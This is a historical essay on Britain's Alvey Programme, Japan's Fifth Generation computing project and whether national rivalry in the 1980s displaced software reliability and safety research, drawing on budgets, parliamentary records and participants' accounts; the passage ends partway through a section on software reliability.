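# Britain's Alvey Programme and Japan's Fifth Generation: does national rivalry displace AI safety research?

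## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the terms of the question

Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build parallel computers that reason by logic. The project ran for eleven years, cost about 54 billion yen, and prompted several other governments to start their own computing programmes. Britain's was the Alvey Programme, a five-year, £350 million research effort that ministers announced in 1983. It was named after John Alvey, the British Telecom engineer who had chaired the inquiry that led to it.

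Much of the case for such programmes, then and since, has rested on the claim that a foreign competitor is about to pull ahead. Many people who work on AI safety fear that a country acting on this claim will spend its money and its best people on more capable machines, put off making them safe, and stop talking to the other side. The 1980s offer a case where the race, if it was one, is long over.

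### What Japan proposed in 1981

In the mid-1970s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) asked JIPDEC, a non-profit computing centre backed by government and industry, to study a computer that would break with existing designs. A committee under Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo took up the work in 1979. The committee and its subcommittee met well over a hundred times before the plan was ready at the end of 1981, according to insiders' accounts collected in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). In October 1981, with much still undecided, the organisers presented the plan to foreign specialists at a four-day conference in Tokyo.

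The committee's reasons were partly domestic. According to the summary in JIPDEC (1982), it worried about an ageing population, a shortage of land and energy, and low productivity on farms and in services. It also thought that Japan, as an economic power, should now lead in computing after decades of catching up with other countries. It expected leading to help Japan meet international competition, give it "bargaining power", and let it contribute to other countries.

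Users would talk to the new machine in everyday language and show it pictures. It would draw on a store of expert knowledge and write its own programs from a description of what the user wanted. The project aimed to build a prototype with about a thousand processors, after three years of basic work, four on subsystems and three on the complete system.

The committee's list also included safety, as engineers then understood it. The committee called high reliability an absolute requirement for a society full of computers. It asked for programming languages that would make programs easier to verify, and it wanted protection against "the danger of a runaway computer". The remedies it had in mind for a runaway were devices that prevent malfunction and, more surprisingly to a present-day reader, greater machine intelligence.

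### Knowledge-based systems

The store of knowledge came from a branch of AI that was then in fashion. A knowledge-based system, or expert system, is a program that captures what a human specialist knows and applies it to tasks such as diagnosis, planning or design. The British called the field intelligent knowledge-based systems, or IKBS. The specialist's knowledge usually takes the form of rules. Two rules from an imaginary garage, in the notation of the programming language Prolog, look like this:

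```
flat_battery(Car)   :- will_not_crank(Car), dim_lights(Car).
charging_fault(Car) :- flat_battery(Car), new_battery(Car).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". A mechanic enters three facts about a car: it will not crank, its lights are dim, and its battery is new. She then asks whether the car has a charging fault. The program finds the second rule, which requires the battery to be both new and flat. The facts don't include a flat battery, so the program checks the first rule, finds that the facts meet both of its conditions, and returns yes. It can also print the chain of rules as its explanation. The mechanic can later add a rule about starter motors without changing the part of the program that does the reasoning.

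This style of computing, in which running a program amounts to proving a statement from rules and facts, is logic programming, and the Japanese planners built everything on it. They measured speed in logical inferences per second, where an inference is roughly one step from a conclusion to its conditions. An early goal was a single-processor machine that could perform 30,000 inferences a second, and the final prototype was to reach between 100 million and 1 billion. Parallel hardware looked like the way to reach those speeds, because one processor can check the lights while another checks the battery, or several can pursue different diagnoses at once.

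### Who paid

MITI and the Japanese computer manufacturers founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo in 1982 to run the project, under the direction of Kazuhiro Fuchi. The companies initially lent it about 40 researchers. MITI paid for all the research, spending roughly 8 billion yen on the first stage, 22 billion on the second, and a little under 25 billion on the last, which ran a year longer than planned. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million at 130 yen to the dollar.

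Creative Computing (1984), an American magazine, reported that the Japanese government had announced about $450 million of "seed money" in October 1981, which industry would match and perhaps double. The MITI official S. Okamatsu described a smaller and less certain budget at the Tokyo conference that month. The government had set aside 15 million yen for the current year, enough for a study. MITI thought the first three years would need some 10 billion yen, and it was still arguing with the Ministry of Finance "day after day". It eventually got about four-fifths of the 10 billion.

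### Why it alarmed other countries

Brian Gaines, a computer scientist in Canada, wrote in 1984 that news of the project had "shocked a drowsy West". In *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, Gaines attributed the shock as much to the source as to the content. Japan had already beaten Western firms in cars and semiconductors, so people believed its plans, and it was now placing AI, which had little prestige at the time, at the centre of a national programme. The British computer scientist Philip Treleaven, who lectured at the Tokyo conference, later recalled in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the visiting government delegations concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products.

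Some of the alarm over the Fifth Generation applied instead to the National Superspeed Computer Project, which MITI was also funding and whose machines could have competed directly with American Cray supercomputers. Gaines complained that much of the press had lumped the two together. The Fifth Generation machines had no established American market to compete in, as their nearest equivalents were specialised AI workstations that sold in small numbers.

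The loudest warning about the project came from Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, a leading builder of expert systems. He had given an invited lecture in Tokyo, where he praised the plan and called for more international collaboration. Back home, according to the historian Colin Garvey, he toured American computer science departments at his own expense to raise the alarm. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which argued that Japan meant to become the world's dominant industrial power through knowledge, and that America needed a large project of its own. The book reached British readers with a recommendation from the computer maker Sir Clive Sinclair. Neil Birss described it as "a call to arms" in his May 1984 review, *Computers that think in Japanese?*.

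Garvey thinks money had a good deal to do with the alarm. American funders had lost patience with AI in the early 1970s, after little more than a decade of broken promises, and a foreign threat could win back support that another promise could not. In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018), Garvey adds that the threat was hollow, since the Japanese plan included no commercial products. Garvey is right about the plan but makes the project sound more innocent than it was, since the committee had written of competition and bargaining power. Gaines saw a commercial logic in the project: chip makers were heading for a surplus that only consumers could absorb, and consumers would need computers that anyone could use. Norbert Szyperski, a West German speaker at the 1981 conference, told his hosts that the project might turn out to be "something like big business, too". Foreign governments had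 some reason to take the project seriously, but much less reason to expect Japanese dominance within ten years.

### How it ended

The project's goals shrank early. By August 1984 Fuchi was saying that budget cuts had hit work on vision, speech and translation hard, according to *Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (Laws, 1984), a summary of a newspaper story for an online discussion group. Five years later he told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the main aim was now parallel processing and the programming that went with it, rather than understanding language. By then the project had mostly abandoned its 1981 goal of a conversational machine.

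The choice of programming language also caused trouble. Prolog tries one rule and, if it fails, backs up and tries another. This is hard to combine with many processors working at once, so ICOT moved to a new language, KL1, in which the machine commits to the first rule whose opening test succeeds and never tries the others. This made parallel machines practical, but it removed the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive for reasoning. Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, in *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), think the loss reduced the project's influence.

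The project did fairly well on its own technical terms. ICOT built five models of parallel machine, the largest with 512 processors, along with an operating system and programming tools. In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), the German logician Wolfgang Bibel praised the demonstration that logic could serve as a single framework for designing hardware and software together. Bibel was hardly neutral, since he had lectured on a closely related subject at the 1981 conference. Feigenbaum had less reason to be kind, but he also accepted the central figure in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), his evaluation with Howard Shrobe. It gives a measured speed of 150 million inferences a second, which was within the planned range. Feigenbaum found that the project had produced nothing a customer could use. The applications never got beyond demonstrations, the programming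 language was outside the mainstream, and the manufacturers who had lent their staff lost interest.

In June 1992 the New York Times reported that the project was "fizzling to a close". The government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. In the article, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, Fuchi remarks that critics had once called the project reckless and now blamed it for missing such grand goals. The Times explained that the computer industry had changed direction while the project had not, but it credited ICOT with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

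Japan did become good at expert systems, but mainly outside the Fifth Generation project, as ordinary companies bought and used the technology. One maker of prefabricated houses invested about $3.5 million and estimated that it was saving $8 million a year. In 1994 Feigenbaum told an American scientific meeting that Japanese applications had caught up with American ones and were multiplying faster, while the United States kept its lead in basic research, according to the Stanford University News Service's *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S.* The 1983 forecast therefore had some basis, but it was wrong about the mechanism and greatly exaggerated the result.

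### Britain in 1981

Two earlier setbacks shaped how Britain received the news from Tokyo. The first was to AI research. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded much of British university science, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill for a personal review of the field, partly because of quarrels inside the AI department at Edinburgh, one of the country's largest. Lighthill was harsh, though he thought well of practical automation and of computer models of the brain. He expected the work in between, on general-purpose robots and the programs to run them, to die out within 25 years.

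His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast with the size of the problem that methods that work on toy examples fail on real ones. The council published his review in 1973, and the government used it as grounds to end support for AI at most British universities.

Some of the talent survived, and the Japanese were using it. Robert Kowalski had worked out at Edinburgh how to read logical clauses as a program, the idea behind Prolog. When ICOT's designers looked for a parallel successor to Prolog, the languages they studied included one by Keith Clark and Steve Gregory of Imperial College London. A British researcher could fairly say that the Japanese government was spending billions on ideas the British government had stopped funding.

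The second blow came when International Computers Limited (ICL), the country's main computer manufacturer, ran out of money in the recession of 1980 and 1981. The Thatcher government, which disliked rescuing companies, guaranteed £200 million of ICL's loans to keep it in business, and new managers took over. Later in 1981 they turned to Fujitsu, one of the Japanese firms behind ICOT, for chip technology. ICL thus came to depend on a Japanese partner in the same year that Japan's plans began to worry British officials.

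### The terms of the question

*Rivalry framing* here means justifying a programme by the need to match or beat another country. The term applies whether or not a real race exists, because people often make the argument without one. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) gives the example of Michael Griffin, an American defence official who in 2018 called for more spending on AI while conceding that "we're not yet in" an arms race. Even historians use "arms race" for the 1980s. Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, applies it to the whole episode that began in Tokyo.

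*Safety research* means research intended to keep computer systems from causing harm. In the 1980s this was mainly work on reliable software and on proofs of correctness, which show mathematically that a program meets its specification. Today it also covers alignment, the effort to make AI models behave as their developers intend, and evaluation, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities.

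*Displacement* is a loss of money, people, attention or cooperation for safety research that would not have occurred without the rivalry framing. It can be absolute or relative. Suppose a country spends £100 million a year on AI research, including £10 million on safety, and a scare about a competitor then pushes the total to £300 million. If safety spending drops to £8 million, the displacement is absolute. If it rises to £15 million, the displacement is relative, because safety research has more money but its share has halved from 10 to 5 per cent.

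Displacement is relative when safety research grows more slowly than AI as a whole. This matters more if every more powerful system brings new dangers that need their own study, because safety research then falls behind even as it grows. It matters less if a good method, once found, works on every later system, because the total amount of safety research is then more important than its share.

Three questions follow for each programme, in the 1980s and now.

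Budgets and staff numbers, where they exist, are the best evidence of whether safety work lost money or people. A minister's silence about safety or speech in praise of it is only weak evidence of a cut or of growth.

The Tokyo conference offers a small example of how easily one can wrongly blame rivalry when the study of a technology's consequences takes second place. Charles Read, who directed a research body for the big British banks and advised Margaret Thatcher on information technology, told the final panel that he had "grave reservations" about the project if the engineering went ahead alone. He wanted parallel studies of how people could and should use the new machines, and new laws to control them. Moto-oka, closing the session, agreed that the uses mattered but said that a lack of resources kept the project from broadening too much. He did not cite competition as a reason.

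The comparison must also be with what would have happened without the rivalry. If fear of a rival created a programme that would not otherwise have existed, any safety research inside it may be a gain, however small its share of the programme.

*Was joint work with the rival given up?* In 1981 joint work was at least a possibility. Okamatsu told the foreign guests that MITI wanted some form of international cooperation in the project and would keep releasing information about it. Jacques-Louis Lions, who headed the French national computing institute, asked whether a country that cooperated with Japan would get all the results and what would happen once the work came close to products, but the minutes record no answer.

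## How Britain decided to run its own programme, 1981 to 1983

Britain had its own programme eighteen months after the Tokyo conference. Some of its designers had wanted one before they heard about Japan's, at first because their research funding was under threat. Keliher (1987) reconstructed these events in *Policy-Making in Information Technology* from interviews with 61 people, including industrialists, civil servants and academics.

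### A threatened cut

The Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC), as the Science Research Council was now called, planned its engineering spending five years ahead. In September 1981 its engineering board decided that microelectronics had done well lately and pencilled in a 25 per cent cut. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC, who chaired the council's information engineering committee, set out to reverse it with David Thomas of the council's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory. They thought their best chance was to propose a national programme so large that it would need far more money.

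Their model was ESPRIT, a programme of joint research that the European Commission had been working on since 1979 for twelve big electronics firms, including GEC, Plessey and ICL. Thomas had told a press seminar earlier in 1981 that success in information technology might depend on cooperative programmes with "massive numbers of staff". AI researchers were lobbying too. Robert Kowalski of Imperial College and Donald Michie of Edinburgh wanted a special programme in IKBS and met Clarke in August to discuss it.

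### The mission to Tokyo

That September, the Department of Industry received MITI's invitation to send observers to the October conference, and it sent six men. Reay Atkinson, a senior official, led them. The others were Charles Read, the banks' research director who voiced "grave reservations" at the final session; Alan Fox, from a Ministry of Defence radar laboratory; and three professors of computing, Roger Needham of Cambridge, Brian Randell of Newcastle and Mike Rogers of Bristol.

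According to Keliher, MITI did not invite foreign companies but was keen to enlist foreign academics. The organisers promoted the project in Japan as academic research for the good of mankind. Computing people elsewhere saw an industrial project meant to give Japanese firms world leadership, and Keliher writes that they took the approach to academics as a "bare-faced attempt at intellectual exploitation". They also suspected that it was meant to distract from Japan's closed markets and its habit of selling abroad below cost. Keliher attributes these suspicions to the profession in general, not to any minister or official, so the passage is better evidence of the profession's mood than of the government's reasons.

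The six came home worried. They told colleagues that the Japanese were very serious about creating a kind of computing unlike anything that existed. The department arranged for the six to brief British industry at the end of January 1982.

Clarke, meanwhile, had not secured more money for his committee. SERC had agreed to an increase only if it came from the board that divided the science budget among the research councils, and he needed a national initiative to persuade that board. In November he wrote to Atkinson to suggest that the department hold a workshop to plan one, but Atkinson didn't have the staff. Brian Oakley, the secretary of SERC, had called on Atkinson that month to get himself invited to the January briefing, and he quickly offered to host the workshop. SERC therefore organised the workshop that produced the first draft of Britain's response to Japan.

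### The Abingdon workshop

The workshop opened on 4 January 1982 at Cosener's House in Abingdon, near Oxford, and lasted four snowbound days. Clarke chaired it, and all six members of the Tokyo team attended, along with officials from the Department of Industry, the Ministry of Defence and SERC, a few more academics and a man from British Telecom.

They proposed to spend £250 million over five years, on top of what government and industry had already committed, and wanted the state to pay the whole cost of long-range research. The programme would focus solely on IKBS. The participants thought Britain had long ago lost the market for standard chips and home electronics, and that knowledge-based systems offered a way round IBM's dominance. One of them insisted to Keliher that the plan was not a "crib of the Japanese programme", though both programmes bet on knowledge-based systems.

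The budget had a broader focus than the slogan. A combined £110 million went to very large scale integration (VLSI), which packs huge numbers of circuits onto one chip, and computer-aided design for such chips. IKBS research and demonstrations got £60 million. The table compares Keliher's figures for the workshop with those for the Alvey Report, which followed later in the year.

| Item (£ million over five years) | Abingdon, January 1982 | Alvey Report, autumn 1982 |
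|---|---|---|
| VLSI chips | 65 | 90 |
| Computer-aided chip design | 45 | 25 |
| Software engineering | 30 | 70 |
| Demonstration projects | 30 (IKBS only) | 58 |
| IKBS research | 30 | 26 |
| Distributed computing | 10 | no separate item |
| Communications | 8 | 19 |
| Man-machine interface | 5 | 44 |
| Silicon brokerage (getting researchers' chips made) | 2 | no separate item |
| Project management | 25 | no separate item |
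| Education | no separate item | 20 |
| **Total** | **250** | **352** |

The workshop participants also concluded that Britain had to integrate the efforts of its own organisations before it considered working with the European Community, the Japanese or anyone else. This left joint work with Japan open as a later step. The participants said that they had produced only a superficial view and that a national consensus would have to wait for industry.

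### The industry briefing and the Alvey Committee

On 29 and 30 January, chairmen and directors from the main British computer, chip, telephone and defence electronics companies met at a London hotel to hear the Tokyo team's report and the Abingdon proposal. Keliher thinks they had never before met as a group. Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, opened the meeting and said he was delighted that no journalists were there, because he wanted the companies to be frank. He told them that no single firm could afford a project of this size and that government laboratories could not solve the problem for them.

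Those at the meeting asked for a committee of inquiry. After Baker had left, Derek Roberts of GEC and John Pickin of Ferranti suggested to a civil servant that John Alvey chair it. They knew Alvey from his years in the Ministry of Defence, where he had placed contracts with companies like theirs. "There was nothing sinister about it", one industrialist told Keliher. Baker, who knew Alvey only slightly, agreed to the choice.

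The committee first met in April 1982. Its twelve members included Alvey and one man each from GEC, Plessey, ICL, the chip maker Inmos and the software house Logica. The Department of Industry had two seats, and the Ministry of Defence had one. Oakley came from SERC, and Read and Needham had both been to Tokyo. The original list had no university member, and Needham joined only after the others had discussed the omission at the first meeting. One member told Keliher that the Abingdon report, though interesting, had come from "the wrong sort of people", meaning academics.

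Alvey wanted to start from the market. In *The Alvey Programme*, a review of the memoir that Oakley later wrote with the journalist Kenneth Owen, Ostler (1990) quotes Alvey as saying that he argued for about an hour at the first meeting that they needed something like a business case, and then gave up. The committee settled on "enabling technologies" instead and adopted four from Abingdon: VLSI, software engineering, IKBS and the man-machine interface, which covered speech, displays and anything else that made computers easier to use.

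In public, ministers tied the inquiry to Japan from the start. In July 1982, the junior industry minister John Butcher answered a question in Parliament about fifth generation computing (Hansard, 1982). He said that the term had been coined in Japan and that British support for the subjects it covered was "rather fragmentary". He said he had appointed the committee because the technology was likely to matter a great deal to British industry.

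### What the committee recommended

The Alvey Report reached ministers in September 1982 and was published in October. It proposed about £350 million of research over five years to "improve our competitive position in world IT markets". Software engineering gained the most from the extra £100 million, receiving £40 million more, and its share of the total rose from 12 to 20 per cent. IKBS research, which had so impressed the visitors to Tokyo, lost £4 million, and its share fell from 12 to about 7 per cent.

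That increase matters for safety research because software engineering included work on reliability and proofs of correctness. The committee also wanted a programme to measure software quality. But Keliher's explanation for the increase doesn't involve safety. The committee had split between chip makers, led by Roberts, and software people, led by Philip Hughes of Logica, and Keliher thinks the two sides traded votes. The software side more than doubled its budget, and chips remained the largest item.

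Kowalski saw a related fight from the academic side. Kowalski (2002), in *A Short Story of My Life and Work*, remembers the drafting of advice for the committee as "chaos". His colleagues at Imperial College wanted the government to back mainstream software engineering and formal methods, which use mathematics to specify programs and check them. Kowalski and some allies wanted Britain to follow Japan's lead and concentrate on logic programming at the expense of other fields. He now calls that a big mistake. It also failed, because the report hardly mentioned logic programming. Had his side won, Britain would have had a fairly clear case of rivalry displacing work on program correctness. (Kowalski would have had a partial answer, since a program written in logic is easier to reason about than most.)

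The chip proposals had little to do with Japan either. The industrialist who drafted them told Keliher that he had refused to start from scratch when the companies had "already bloody well done this in the context of Europe". Instead, he edited the draft written for ESPRIT. The largest item in Britain's response to the Fifth Generation therefore came mostly from a European plan that predated the Japanese project.

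### Eight months in Whitehall

Margaret Thatcher's government had promised to interfere less in industry, but it now had a proposal to pay competing companies to do research together. Officials at the Cabinet Office asked why the money should go to information technology rather than biotechnology. The proposal apparently passed the Treasury's "Red Jelly Test", as one official called it, in which he replaced the name of the technology with "red jelly" throughout a proposal and considered the case bad if it read just as well.

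The committee wanted firms to share "pre-competitive" research, meaning work far enough from a product that rivals could do it together, but Thatcher questioned whether a Japanese practice would suit British companies. Japan was thus the model for the programme as well as the reason for it. Treleaven thought the Fifth Generation project's main effect abroad was to change how governments organised research, and that industry and universities in Europe had previously had very little contact. He overstates the change in Britain, where people from industry made up about half of a typical SERC computing committee, and at least seven of the twelve members of the Alvey Committee had already served on such committees together.

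Thatcher also objected to the terms. The report recommended that the government pay 90 per cent of the cost of industrial research whose results would be widely shared, and 50 per cent of the rest. Ministers thought that a company paying only a tenth would not take the work seriously. The Treasury would have settled for 60 per cent overall, but one official recalled her saying "fifty or nothing". She telephoned Lord Weinstock, the head of GEC, for evidence that the big companies were committed enough to lend their staff. A European official beside her at dinner then told her about ESPRIT, and the next morning she asked why Britain was duplicating it.

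Ministers argued about who should pay and who should be in charge, but Keliher reports none who doubted that Japan was a threat. As late as 22 March 1983, the education minister William Shelton said only that the government was considering the report (Hansard, 1983), although extra money for training and research in information technology had been announced the previous December.

Patrick Jenkin, the industry secretary, finally announced the programme on 28 April 1983, in a statement that Lord Trefgarne repeated in the House of Lords (Hansard, 1983). The government accepted the four technologies and the £350 million budget. Companies would do £300 million of the research and pay for half of it, and universities would do the other £50 million at public expense. The government's share was therefore about £200 million, some £34 million less than the committee had asked for. The Department of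 Industry was to provide £110 million, SERC £50 million and the Ministry of Defence £40 million.

The most important line in the statement for the question of displacement is that the money would "not add to existing allocations" over the period of the government's current spending plans. A programme paid for out of existing budgets can take money from other research. But the department and the Treasury had settled the Alvey funding in the spending round of autumn 1982, so the existing budgets may already have included the programme's money. The wording therefore doesn't show whether Alvey took money from other research, or from which research if it did.

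The statement referred to "the increasing threat of overseas competition" but did not name Japan. Trefgarne named it as soon as peers questioned him, saying that the Japanese were making a major national effort and Britain had to respond. The opposition complained that the government had acted too slowly and offered too little money. Lord Avebury, a Liberal, said that a country that took this long to react would not stand much of a chance against the Japanese. Peers also asked about graduates, small firms, trade unions and the security risks of involving multinational companies, but nobody asked whether the new systems would be reliable or safe.

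Ostler, who had worked both in Fujitsu's laboratories and in the British directorate that succeeded Alvey's, later questioned the reasoning behind Jenkin's statement. Jenkin had promised British industry "secure access to the new technology", which implied that someone might withhold it. Ostler pointed out that nobody had suggested British customers would be unable to buy Japanese products, and that British researchers could find work with foreign employers. The managers and shareholders of British electronics companies, several of which were represented on the committee, had the most to lose, at least at first, along with a government that wanted some control over those companies.

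### How much was due to Japan

*UK response to the 'fifth generation'* (Alvey, 1983), published that May, describes Alvey's committee as the government's response to the Japanese programme. In a Lords debate the following January, the physicist Lord Flowers called the proposals "a direct response" to Japan's plans (Hansard, 1984). But he complained that outside IKBS the programme had left out declarative languages, the family to which Prolog belongs, although Britain was for the moment ahead of Japan in them. The omission was odd for a direct response, because these languages were part of Japan's plan and the part where Britain was strongest.

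Ostler's reading is more convincing. He concluded from Oakley and Owen's memoir that Alvey was more than a panic reaction to Tokyo, but he also thought that "panic talk" about the Japanese had helped to sell it. This fits the order of events. Thomas's call for big programmes, the approach from Kowalski and Michie, the plan to reverse the SERC cut and the European model all came before the conference, but none had produced any money. Clarke had tried several ways to get the cut reversed, without success. The Tokyo mission then gave him an interested government department and a room full of company chairmen.

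Without the Japanese scare, Britain would probably still have had a similar programme. Its three largest firms in the field were already in ESPRIT. The Ministry of Defence had been planning its own chip programme, which it folded into Alvey, and officials at the Department of Industry suspected that the big companies would have done much of the chip work anyway, with their own money or the ministry's. But it is hard to believe that the total would have come near £350 million. The rivalry therefore explains part of the Alvey budget, and perhaps more of the spending on software than on chips. The same officials considered software engineering the most important part of the programme, "the glue" that held it together, and they did not say that industry would have done that work anyway.

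### Whether Britain turned Japan down

A common account is that Japan invited Britain to join the Fifth Generation project and Britain refused. Kowalski writes that Japan invited the governments of Britain, France and Germany to participate, and that after the Alvey Committee reported, the British government "decided to decline the Japanese invitation and to go it alone". He was close to the events and led the logic programming group that was the obvious British partner for ICOT, but he was writing two decades later about a decision that other people made.

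Keliher describes a more limited invitation, in which MITI asked the Department of Industry to send observers to a conference. The Japanese also wanted foreign academics to work on the project, but inviting individual researchers is not the same as offering their government a partnership. MITI talked of cooperation at the conference, but the minutes record no terms. Neither Keliher's history nor the government's statement to Parliament mentions any fuller offer after that.

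British officials did consider cooperation, and they had a current example of it. ICL announced its agreement with Fujitsu on 7 October 1981, days before the conference (the press notices are in the Centre for Computing History's *75549 ICL and Fujitsu Merger File*). The Computer Conservation Society (2008) credits the agreement with the new range of British-made machines that ICL sold from 1985.

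According to Oakley and Owen's memoir, the ICL talks influenced the mission's conclusions about Japan. The mission concluded that collaboration looked possible only in very specific areas, which individual companies would have to agree between themselves, and that Britain would do better to copy the Japanese approach than to try to join the Japanese programme. This was the closest Britain came to a refusal, and it seems to have owed as much to commercial experience as to fear. Some officials remained wary of the ICL deal. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Japan* (2014) quotes an Inland Revenue minute about a ministerial visit. The minute mentions "pleasant statements" about the arrangement and adds that "there is no question that Japanese interests come first".

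The Alvey Report itself seems to have been open to cooperation with Japan. In the Lords, Avebury cited it as suggesting that Britain might work with the Japanese on specific projects once a big programme at home had given it "something to offer them". The Abingdon workshop had also put the home programme first, and the report, as Avebury described it, added a bargaining reason for doing so. Avebury asked whether the government accepted the point. Trefgarne did not answer at first. When Avebury asked again, Trefgarne replied that cooperation was "certainly not ruled out in the future" but was not envisaged under the present proposals.

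The government also dealt with Japan in other ways. Thatcher went to Tokyo in September 1982, the month her ministers received the Alvey Report. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation (2012) lists her office's file on the trip as *Japan (Prime Minister's visit to Japan, September 1982; proposed technology agreement)*, and its summary of her talks with the Japanese prime minister, Zenko Suzuki, puts a technology agreement first among the subjects.

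Britain therefore postponed cooperation rather than rejecting it, but the rivalry did affect which partners had to wait. The Abingdon workshop had given cooperation with Europe and Japan the same priority, below integrating Britain's own efforts. Yet by April 1983 British companies were already taking part in ESPRIT alongside the new national programme, while work with Japan was "not envisaged". This was partly because ESPRIT had a budget, rules and three British founder members, while the Fifth Generation project offered British companies nothing comparable to join.

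### Contact with ICOT after 1983

Contact resumed within about two years. A British party led by the Alvey directorate, the office that ran the programme, visited ICOT, and a Japanese delegation made a return visit from 21 to 25 October 1985. Hansard (1985) lists nine delegates, six from the companies behind the project (NEC, Toshiba, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Matsushita and Mitsubishi) and three from ICOT. They went to the directorate and several of the organisations it was funding.

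The exchange led to nothing immediate. Butcher told the Commons that month that the directorate had no plans to visit Japan or the United States to discuss joint projects, and that he knew of no further visits from the Japanese. He added that anyone wanting to exploit the programme's results outside the European Community would need the industry secretary's agreement.

The Department of Trade and Industry and ICOT exchanged a memorandum of understanding in Tokyo in December 1988, when most of the Alvey money was already committed and the Fifth Generation project was in its seventh year. Timothy Walker, who had run administration at the Alvey directorate and now headed its successor, acted for the department. Hiroichi Hiroshige, an ICOT executive who had been in the 1985 delegation, acted for the institute. The memorandum was meant to help the British directorate send researchers to ICOT,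 and the two sides also held joint symposia in 1989 and 1990. Hiroshige later described the interactions as significant but did not say how many researchers went. Nothing in his account suggests that they worked on reliability or safety in particular.

Companies made their own arrangements. Fujitsu funded a research project from 1990 to 1995 in Kowalski's group at Imperial College, the group that had once seemed the natural partner for the whole Japanese effort.

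In 1994 Hiroshige wrote to the Department of Trade and Industry to give six months' notice that the memorandum would end. ICOT was about to finish its work and close its research centre, and he hoped the department would keep its ties with Japanese computer scientists.

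## What the Alvey Programme paid for, and its work on safety

Brian Oakley left SERC in 1983 to direct the Alvey Programme. Ministers had promised it £200 million of public money, and companies were to add £150 million. His directorate announced its first big joint project in April 1984 and started its last at the end of 1986. By then, according to Keliher, it had committed £150 million to 115 companies. Jones and Thomas (2022), in *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK*, count 210 projects in all, with 2,500 people working on them at the peak.

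### Where the money went

The table compares the Alvey Report's recommendations with Keliher's figures for spending up to June 1987. The industry figures are based on the assumption that companies matched their government grants pound for pound, which Keliher found no way to prove or disprove.

| Area (£ million) | Alvey Report | Spent by June 1987 | Public money | Industry money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
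| VLSI chips and chip design | 115 | 132 | 74 | 58 |
| Software engineering | 70 | 54 | 33 | 21 |
| Demonstration projects | 58 | 43 | 26 | 17 |
| Man-machine interface | 44 | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| IKBS | 26 | 51 | 33 | 18 |
| Communications | 19 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Education | 20 | none listed | none listed | none listed |
| **Total** | **352** | **333** | **202** | **131** |

Software engineering, the field where safety research most naturally belonged, received £16 million less than the committee had recommended, and its share of the total fell from 20 to 16 per cent. IKBS, the field that most people associated with Japan, received almost twice its recommended sum. Keliher's interviews point to causes other than rivalry with Japan, even though the shift looks like a result of it. One of his sources thought the extra IKBS money had come out of the demonstration projects. Software engineering seems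 to have lacked willing companies rather than money. Only 34 companies joined its collaborative projects, out of perhaps 15,000 in the British software industry, which had little tradition of research. A spokesman for a major software house told Keliher that the availability of money hadn't been a problem.

### Who chose the projects

Each of the four technologies had its own director, who drew up a strategy with the help of advisory committees. The director for chips could approve projects of up to £250,000 himself. Larger ones went to the board of directors, which included people on loan from GEC, Plessey and ICL. A company normally had to find partners before the government would pay half the costs. At first the directorate funded projects first come, first served, but many of the people Keliher interviewed were adamant that it later gave the big firms "fair shares".

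The chip programme gave them good reason to think so. British manufacturers disagreed about how best to make advanced chips, so the directorate paid for work on six complete manufacturing processes. One was a £7 million project at Ferranti, which had no partners, to refine a process it had used for years. A rival technologist called the process "bankrupt". A senior Alvey official defended the grant by saying that Ferranti sold its chips to the public, in power drills and toys, while GEC and Plessey worked mainly for the military.

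Keliher's explanation is that neither the Alvey Report nor the directorate stated a purpose for the programme beyond better technology, so the largest companies followed their own plans. GEC received £18.8 million, Plessey £15.6 million, ICL £11.9 million, British Telecom £10.3 million and Ferranti £8.2 million, together more than two-fifths of the money that went to companies. A software executive said his firm had joined to "do the R&D we thought we wanted to do anyway". Bill Fawcett, the director for chips, saw nothing wrong with that. In the memoir that Ostler reviewed, he argued that if Alvey was paying GEC and Plessey for things they would not otherwise do, either Alvey or the companies had made a mistake. On that reasoning, much of the chip money paid for research that would have happened without any Japanese threat.

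The Ministry of Defence strongly influenced the chip programme. It paid a fifth of the public money, but it supplied Fawcett and most of the members of two committees that advised him. Keliher roughly estimated from the project descriptions that half of the chip work by value, a fifth of the software engineering and a tenth of the IKBS work was wholly or mainly for defence.

The minister Geoffrey Pattie, by contrast, told Parliament that no Alvey software project was "specifically defence related" and that the Ministry of Defence's only role so far was to supervise one academic study costing £10,000 (Hansard, 21 October 1985). Both men may have been right, since a general tool can still suit one kind of customer best. The software strategy was aimed at large, complex systems of the kind that defence and telephone companies build, and several people complained to Keliher that it had little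 to offer a bank.

This bias may have helped safety research. One academic told Keliher that commercial customers mostly want software they can adapt, whereas the military wants it above all to be "safe and secure". He meant this as a criticism of Alvey, but a programme with more banks and retailers in it would probably have spent less on reliability.

Alvey did leave one field, databases, short of money. The committee had left databases out of its report because it thought they needed no special support. The directorate took the omission as an instruction and warned applicants that database proposals would fail. A member of the committee complained to Keliher that there had been "damn little" money for databases, which nobody on the committee had intended. A national programme can therefore harm a subject by leaving it out, but Alvey included reliability and formal methods.

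### Estimating how often a program will fail

The software strategy's long-term goal was an "information system factory", a set of connected tools that engineers would use to assemble programs from ready-made parts. Reliability and security were among its aims. The panel that advised the director on reliability and metrics (the measurement of software quality) was the only one of his panels without a public-sector member, so no safety regulator sat on it.

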